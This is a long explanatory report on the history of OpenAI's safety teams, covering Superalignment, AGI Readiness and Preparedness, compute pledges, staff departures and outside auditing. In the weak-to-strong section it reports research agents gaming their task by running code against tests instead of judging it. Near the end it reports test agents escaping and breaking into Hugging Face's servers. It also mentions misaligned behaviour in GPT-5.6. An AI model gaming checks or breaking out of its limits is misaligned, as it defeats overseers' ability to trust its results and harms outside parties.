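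A model with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In the invented example, a model that has recovered 80% of the gap still gets 16% of the reviews wrong, which would be a poor result for a system meant to catch dangerous behavior.

### Where that research stands in 2026

The paper started a sizable field. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites versions for image models, reasoning and debates between models, along with several attempts to explain the effect mathematically. Still, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) called substantial weak-to-strong generalization a challenging goal that needed more investigation.

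The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

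This is recognizably the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI proposed in 2023, at least for one narrow problem. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also worked on the original OpenAI paper, are two of the five authors, but they did this work for Anthropic.

The agents' success did not transfer everywhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on the company's own training systems. Some agents also cheated. One was supposed to have the strong model judge whether pieces of code were correct, but it ran the code against tests and read off the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They had also chosen a problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack.

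In August, Anthropic extended the approach to ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Deciding whether a superintelligence is safe would probably require that kind of research, so the central difficulty of the 2023 plan remains.

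### How the team ended

Sutskever had lost his position of influence six months before the team closed. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Altman and gave him the news. When most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he "deeply regretted" taking part. Altman returned as chief executive and Sutskever left the board.

Some reports said Sutskever continued to lead the team remotely after that. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited sources who denied this, saying he never returned to work and did not help direct the team after Thanksgiving. If so, Leike ran Superalignment without its better-known leader for about half of its existence. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power.

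Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday, 14 May 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, and he endorsed the company's leaders, including Jakub Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist.

Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was at times "struggling for compute", and was finding it harder to do its research. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* also quotes his appeal for OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company". Leike went on to co-lead the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

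The two farewells give very different impressions of the company, and there are reasons to give Leike's more weight. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, hadn't known about it, and that the company had never used it. Even so, someone who stood to lose a fortune had good reason to be polite. Sutskever had also been much less complimentary in private. Before the attempt to remove Altman, he wrote memos in which, according to Farrow and Marantz, he concluded that Altman's conduct did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

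Leike had raised this complaint before he left. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he wrote to board members that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He described OpenAI's priorities as products and revenue first, model capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post that Saturday. They thanked him and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. A copy on a developers' forum, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, includes a promise to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". They also said it would be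 acceptable for safety work to delay a release. The company formed a board-level safety committee that same month.

The joint post heavily emphasized close feedback, rigorous testing and "empirical understanding". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would now concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. That reading fits the company's later view that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

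Losing two leaders in a week was a serious blow, but it didn't force OpenAI to close the Superalignment team. The company had a new chief scientist ready when Sutskever left, and it could have appointed a new head of Superalignment too. Instead, it spread the researchers among other groups. The team probably ended for a combination of reasons: after November 2023 it had no one powerful to defend it, its remaining leader had fallen out with management over priorities, and management no longer thought its work needed a separate team. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most.

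### Did OpenAI break its promise?

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

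The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, which could suggest that the team was being punished for Sutskever's vote. Another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts may be correct, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and then lost the one person who could get it more.

Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team had received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

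Almost all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both The New Yorker and Fortune, so the two articles may not be fully independent. But the articles agree with each other and with what Leike said publicly, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them. The team very likely got far less than its members expected.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total. That total could have been split into 5 units a year, or into 1 or 2 units a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year.

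The 1 to 2% is also a share of a different total, the company's compute while the team existed, which was probably growing. If OpenAI had doubled its capacity to 200 units by early 2024, 1 to 2% would be 2 to 4 units, which is far below 20 but fairly close to 5. On the more generous readings, the team may have been only somewhat behind schedule when it closed. Murati's reported answer to Leike counts against those readings, because an executive who expected to deliver most of the compute later could have told him to wait.

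In a July 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to devote 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their question was broader than OpenAI's original pledge, which covered only the compute the company had secured when it made the pledge and was for superintelligence alignment rather than AI safety in general.

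OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter on 31 July that the company was keeping its commitment. He wrote that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not to one team. In his answer on computing power, he did not say how much OpenAI had used so far. Altman repeated Kwon's position on X, describing a commitment of at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

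OpenAI's original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, and in the more detailed version it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to a team. Readers could easily have missed this, because the opening lines mention the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. But the announcement doesn't support the wider claim that any safety work counts. In it, OpenAI described superintelligence alignment as separate from its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer, so the pledge didn't cover work like a filter that keeps ChatGPT from producing harmful images.

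The pledge also becomes easier to keep as OpenAI grows, because it refers to a fixed amount of computing power from 2023. In the example above, 20 units are a fifth of what the company had then, but they would be only 2% of its capacity once it had 1,000. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the most literal version of the pledge by putting the promised amount into superintelligence alignment through other teams. That would not help the researchers who had joined or stayed because of the pledge.

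### Who left and who stayed

By Daniel Kokotajlo's count in August 2024, about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left over several months. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman among those who had left. Burns, Kirchner and Wu co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. Including Sutskever and Leike, at least five of its twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication.

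Kokotajlo was well informed but not neutral. He worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he quit because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He still had friends doing safety work there, but he was counting from outside the company, and it isn't obvious who belongs in a category like "AGI safety staff". He couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks.

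An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not address Kokotajlo's count, and the company offered no alternative number. Turnover is high anyway in a fast-growing field with rich competitors, so it would help to know how many people left OpenAI's other research groups over the same period. Still, losing 14 of 30 people in a few months is a lot for any research group.

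How much this matters depends partly on whether the work was worth doing. Goldman noted that prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AGI were exaggerated and AGI was decades away. If they were right, OpenAI lost talented people but not much protection. But she also pointed out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective methods for controlling existing models, including ways to stop them from writing malware or helping someone make a biological weapon. Losing these researchers can therefore affect current products too.

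Some of the work continued. Kokotajlo himself said that some former Superalignment members had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could work on similar projects. This agrees with what Kolter told the court in 2026. OpenAI has not said how many of the 25 moved. Those who did no longer had their own team to request computing power for the whole problem.

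## Why was the AGI Readiness team dissolved five months later?

OpenAI gave no reason for dissolving its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as heise online's *OpenAI dissolves AGI consulting team* pointed out. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced the dissolution in two sentences of a long farewell essay. He explained in detail why he was leaving, but not why OpenAI was breaking up the team instead of finding a new leader. The most likely explanation is that the team had formed around one senior adviser, and OpenAI had just announced another team, Mission Alignment, that could take over some of its projects.

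### What the team did

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist and then as head of policy research. His last title was senior advisor for AGI readiness, and he called advising the company's executives and board "essentially my dream job". He used "readiness" to mean the world's as well as OpenAI's, and he thought the world would manage AI partly by "regulating OpenAI and other companies". Part of the team's job was therefore to think about how governments should control OpenAI.

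The external red teaming program and the early system cards were the most practical results of the teams Brundage led, because they changed what OpenAI did before releasing a model. The teams also published research on compute governance, the idea of influencing AI development through the chips it needs. A government can count chips and stop people from buying them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas software is easy to copy in secret. A paper that Brundage worked on described computing hardware as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." In its last months, the team was developing a scale of AI levels to replace the single threshold that the term AGI suggests. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would still publish a paper on it.

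This work differs a good deal from technical alignment research. If OpenAI's alignment researchers find that a new model reliably does what its users intend, they can support that conclusion with experiments that other researchers could repeat. Someone advising on readiness still has to ask whether someone could steal the model, whether managers would delay a launch after a bad test result, and whether any regulator understands what the company has built. The answers depend on people and institutions, and the adviser mainly produces advice, which executives are free to ignore. As a result, such a team has difficulty showing that it is succeeding, and a company can fairly easily decide to do without it.

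### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage wanted to publish more than OpenAI would let him. The company had become so prominent, and so many people examined what it published, that he found it hard to write about every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) described a similar earlier dispute, in which Altman criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

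He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. It is hard to be impartial about close colleagues, and Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. This mattered especially for his belief that AI was improving very quickly and governments needed to act sooner, because listeners often dismiss that as hype when it comes from someone at an AI company.

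Finally, Brundage thought he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he expected to be more useful to the rest of the world from outside the company. He didn't list those gaps in the essay, so an outsider can't check whether OpenAI has closed them.

In the essay's most widely quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't dispute this. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He didn't list the lack of readiness among his reasons for leaving, though it helps explain why he planned to spend the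 rest of his career on AI policy.

Brundage called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could do, described recent additions to the board as "steps in the right direction", and was glad that the company was investing more in safety culture. He also told colleagues to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. His praise is probably sincere, but he thanked Altman and Kwon, among many others, for comments on drafts of the essay, so he may have held back his harshest criticisms.

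An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision and was "deeply grateful for his contributions", in a statement carried by NBC DFW. The statement was about Brundage's plans and did not explain why OpenAI dissolved the team. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a critical article, went well beyond anything Brundage wrote. It described him as one of the last of OpenAI's old guard on safety and governance, and his exit as another sign that the company "as we knew it, is dead".

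### What happened to the team's members

The team's economists continued to work on economics under the new chief economist, but Brundage did not say which teams the others would join. Rosie Campbell's case is an example of how reassignment could turn out for someone whose subject did not clearly belong to another team.

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the service through which developers use the company's models. She later moved to policy research and worked closely with Brundage on tests of dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and the possible sentience of digital systems. In late 2024 she told colleagues in a farewell message that she was leaving because she could pursue the mission better elsewhere now that Brundage was gone and the team dissolved. She was glad that OpenAI had supported such neglected and slightly odd research, but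 saw no place to continue it there. Changes at the company over the previous year had also unsettled her. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not just to build AGI, and asked them to consider that their approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

Campbell repeated some of this under oath on 7 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that members of the dissolved team had the chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but that she didn't see one where she could focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that work. Her account makes the process sound more like an internal job search than a transfer of people and their projects, at least for her.

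She also told the jury that the team was particularly concerned about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability. Brundage barely mentioned this subject when he described the team. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate for such a company, so the team's conclusions on this subject could also have been awkward for its employer. There is no evidence that OpenAI closed the team for that reason.

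*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports Campbell's testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 but became more concerned with commercial products while she was there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. Brundage welcomed recent additions to the board, but he may have meant different directors, since he wrote almost a year after Altman's return.

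OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether developing AI required massive computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Many people at OpenAI would disagree, since they think the company has to build AGI itself to make sure it goes well.

Campbell's account of her departure matches what she had told colleagues in 2024, long before the trial, although witnesses are likely to help the side that calls them. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle whether she was right about the company. The judge had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

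AGI Readiness ended much more calmly than Superalignment. Leike resigned with a public complaint about products, safety and scarce computing power, while Brundage left on good terms and described his exit as a choice about where he could do the most good. Policy research needs little computing power, so the team and the company had less to fight over, and OpenAI had made the team no public promise that anyone could accuse it of breaking. Still, in both cases the leader left, OpenAI broke up the team, and the remaining members had to fit into other parts of the company.

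### Is this work better done outside?

Brundage claimed only that "some kinds of policy research" were better done outside a company, and he thought this was less often true of technical safety and security work. He also wanted some people to stay inside OpenAI and push it toward good policies. His later career is a reasonable test of the claim, though only one case.

In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the most advanced AI companies. When it launched publicly in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage told Kahn that he learned at OpenAI how much AI companies "write their own rules", since nobody forces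 them to have outside experts check their safety.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as a check that would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information the company doesn't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's outside testing, with limited access, while the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. In a sense, auditors would ask from outside what Brundage used to ask OpenAI's board, which was whether the company was ready for what it was building.

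Independence from OpenAI was hard to arrange. When Brundage left, OpenAI offered his new venture money, free use of its models and early access to new ones. OpenAI would have had no right to review the venture's publications beforehand. AVERI now refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts model credits from several of the companies, including OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its advisers at launch included Dean Ball, who announced five months later that he was joining OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures.

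AVERI's best-known practical project so far is a test of a Google model in the summer of 2026. Outside testers usually have to send their questions to the company's own servers. The company could then train its next model on those questions, which would make the test useless. The testers could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies almost never hand one over. AVERI and Google instead used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read:

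1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that the enclave would run.
2. Google put in an encrypted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI put in encrypted safety questions that had never been released.
3. The model answered the questions inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Google DeepMind (2026) expects the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those for cybersecurity. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by the group whose software ran the test, confirms that AVERI never saw the model's internals and Google never saw the questions or answers. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The model was also small enough to run on one chip. The test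 showed that the method can work, but the public did not learn how safe the model was, because AVERI gave its results only to Google.

Even so, Brundage could hardly have done this from OpenAI, because Google would have been inviting a competitor to test its model. He can also support laws that bind OpenAI without being suspected of speaking for the company. AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315, which will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. OpenAI has since endorsed a measure that would also require such audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is unclear how much AVERI contributed to either development.

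The case against working outside the company is mostly about access to information. Brundage expected to lose some information about the latest systems when he left, though he thought enough was public to justify urgency. Settling a dispute over one model's behavior can require much more. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, which is probably what a safety researcher would most want to know. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described safety claims about AI as resting entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by testers they choose.

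Companies have begun to try an arrangement between the two. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside organizations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These rules matter because embedded assessors may develop the bias that Brundage left to avoid. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticize people who are "almost your friends". But he also thinks a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, so they need access to people above all.

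Brundage's record since 2024 supports his claim as it applies to public research and advocacy, which benefit greatly from independence and freedom to publish. The record is much weaker support for the claim as it applies to the advice he used to give OpenAI's executives and board. An outsider can publish a list of the company's weaknesses, but usually has to find them without an employee's access to information, and can't object in an internal meeting before a launch.

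## Was the Preparedness team disbanded in 2026, and who runs safety at OpenAI now?

Preparedness is the only one of the four teams that OpenAI denies closing. In July 2026 it lost its leader and probably its separate place in the company, while specialists in different subjects carried on its work. "Disbanded" is a defensible word for that, but it suggests a more abrupt change than took place. Preparedness had already had three leaders in under three years, and OpenAI had described its work as spread over several teams long before the Financial Times did.

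### Three leaders in three years

OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, and Mądry took leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead it. The team's job was to find out whether OpenAI's most advanced models could help cause a catastrophe, and to write a "risk-informed development policy". That policy became the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities and which safeguards each rating requires.

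He held it for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning research without announcing the change, Obsolete reported the following April, citing The Information. Days later, a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it isn't absurd for the summer of 2024, when Sutskever and Leike had just left and OpenAI had broken up their team.

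Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, began managing the team's daily work. Candela stayed in the role for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, and that he was writing code again after 11 years. The post was cheerful and doesn't read like a protest. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

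More important for the later dispute, the same spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organization and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities and others on evaluations or safety mitigations. The company had also put the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that Sandhini Agarwal then chaired, in charge of governing all of that work. OpenAI was therefore describing a distributed arrangement sixteen months before the Financial Times reported one, and it did not present this as the end of the Preparedness team.

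The head of Preparedness post seems to have stayed empty for most of the next year. OpenAI filled it in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, the same month Platformer broke the news about Mission Alignment. Altman announced on X that the new head would prepare for and mitigate severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The appointment is some evidence against reading the end of Mission Alignment as a retreat from safety, because Preparedness's work of measuring catastrophic risks is much closer to what most people mean by AI safety than Mission Alignment's work of explaining the company's mission.

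Scandinaro led the team for about six months, so nobody has held the job for a full year. This turnover is a weakness because the work depends on consistent judgment. If one head accepts a model's score on a biology test in spring and another has to judge a slightly higher score in autumn, the second needs to know how the first decided and which doubts the written report left out.

### The merger of safety and research

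On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving OpenAI. Maxwell Zeff wrote that Heidecke joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and took over Safety Systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to cofound Thinking Machines Lab. His job included preparedness work, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. It also covered model alignment and reward systems that use written rules to help decide which answers training should favor. OpenAI had described Preparedness and Safety Systems as separate teams in 2023, so the two had evidently moved closer together before the summer of 2026.

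Heidecke's exit followed a reorganization. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

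Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which gave the company "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". For example, suppose a company releases a model every six months and keeps the last four weeks for safety tests. If it starts releasing one every six weeks, the same tests take up most of the cycle, and the company has almost no time to fix a serious problem found in the final week. Safety researchers who work with the developers from the beginning can catch some problems while the model is still in training.

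Chen said in a statement to Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched that same week, is an example of why that might help. OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones, and training is the natural place to correct such faults.

If releases come too fast for the safety teams to coordinate, a company can reorganize the teams or release models less often. Chen discusses only the first option in published remarks. Critics cited in general terms by The Next Web argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

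Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. It also offered a more generous explanation, that the industry is immature and the points at which a model needs safety checks may keep changing as OpenAI works out how to build its products. It acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for the darker alternative, that Chen's reasons were a cover for cutting safety procedures to release products faster. That was a fair assessment in July. A memo about coordination would be expected in either case, so it is weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

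### The other departures of 2026

Heidecke left in the same summer as several colleagues with related jobs. Achiam had told staff earlier that week that he was leaving. Axios reported that Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July. Her departure is a significant loss because of her work on the Safety Advisory Group. She may no longer have been its chair, since the group's leaders serve one-year terms and hers began around February 2025.

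Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August, after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* described her as reportedly the only dedicated ethicist at the company. If so, her departure left OpenAI without one, whereas Heidecke's left a large organization and an experienced deputy in place.

The commentator's newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on who is included. That uncertainty is reasonable. Andrea Vallone, whom Gizmodo listed, led safety research related to mental health, and Achiam's last job was to study how AI would change the world. Neither departure is much evidence about whether OpenAI can still test a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

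Executives with no safety role were leaving too. Fidji Simo, the company's second most senior executive, stepped down in July after a medical leave and stayed on as an adviser. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced their exits in August. One person familiar with the changes told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders and should have done so long before. Axios tied the turnover to the company's preparations to go public and to Brockman's effort to build a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

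This wider turnover makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was singling out safety, but the company still lost what Heidecke and Agarwal knew about testing models, and a new head of sales can't replace that. Staff were also uneasy. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeated one source's comment to the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". The source did not explain what "the ball" meant. It could be safety, but the race with Anthropic fits at least as well.

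### The August dispute

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. Other outlets repeated the story within hours. On 18 August OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, is TNW's article and includes both the original report and the correction.

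OpenAI also contacted Engadget, which updated its story, Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, to include the denial. Engadget understands that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness but that nothing else about the team has changed. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and moved to working on what happens when AI systems can improve themselves.

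Much of what sounded like a flat contradiction was therefore common ground:

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI still works on catastrophic risks | Agreed |
| Senior specialists inside existing teams are responsible for separate subjects | Agreed. The Financial Times mentioned biology and cybersecurity; OpenAI added chemical risks and AI self-improvement |
| Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness | Not in dispute. Engadget understands that this is the only change |
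| The Preparedness team ended as a unit in late July | **Disputed.** The Financial Times reported it; OpenAI denies it |
| No single team sees all the catastrophic risks together | Constantin's conclusion. OpenAI says that the specialists all report to Jain |

The outlets covering the closure were repeating one report, so the number of headlines adds nothing to the evidence. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing but had not. However, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW added the correction, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to dislike the word "disbanded" while preparing to sell shares to the public.

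CTech's summary also wrongly describes AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, which makes the closure look like the last step in a sequence. Preparedness is almost a year older than Mission Alignment, and neither of the other teams had the job of measuring dangerous capabilities.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a team. Suppose a hospital moved the head of its infection-control department to another job, assigned the ten staff to different wards, and had the most senior of them report to the chief physician. Infection control would continue, and if the staff still met every Monday, the hospital could honestly say it had an infection-control team. But a nurse who used to phone the head about an unfamiliar fever might feel that the team was gone.

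OpenAI's denial doesn't make clear what the equivalent of the Monday meeting is now. The spokesperson mentioned research leaders for the separate subjects but did not name anyone who leads Preparedness as a whole. If Engadget is right that only the leader changed, then most likely nobody replaced Scandinaro and Jain took over supervising the specialists directly.

That would matter most for dangers that span several subjects. A model might be unable to design a dangerous virus but still able to break into a laboratory's computers and steal a design. Separate biology and cybersecurity tests could each show a tolerable risk, but someone responsible for both subjects is more likely to combine the results and see the problem.

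The Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on all of these risks before advising management, so Constantin probably went too far in concluding that no single team had the whole picture. But a committee mostly works with evidence that others bring to it. The head of Preparedness could decide what to test and had no other large organization to run. Jain has to oversee the catastrophic risks alongside everything else in Safety Systems, including protections for people who use ChatGPT every day.

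It is also possible that little changed in practice. Several teams already shared the preparedness work in April 2025, and Scandinaro had only about six months to bring it back together. If that never happened, there was no central group to break up, and OpenAI's denial is more accurate than the headlines. If Scandinaro did rebuild a central group in the spring, the July change undid it. OpenAI could settle much of this by saying how many people worked in Preparedness in June and how many do now.

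Brockman, the company's president, defended the restructuring. According to CTech, he said that OpenAI's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen had made nearly the same argument in July, which suggests that the change to Preparedness was part of the earlier merger. The dates also fit, since Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July, when the Financial Times says the team closed. By then Brockman also ran OpenAI's product teams and had just taken on its sales strategy. He therefore had good reason to want safety work to fit smoothly into launches, but that doesn't mean he wanted it to be able to stop them.

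The timing drew extra attention because OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they mishandled such information, but it did not say what the information was.

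Kanchwala (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, that the accusation included sharing material with an outside AI safety organization. The early reports didn't name the organization. Korbak later pointed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his work and that the company gave him no further details.

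The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems, such as by keeping a model's written reasoning readable. The researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Balesni says the three were dismissed because they put safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

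OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It repeated that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

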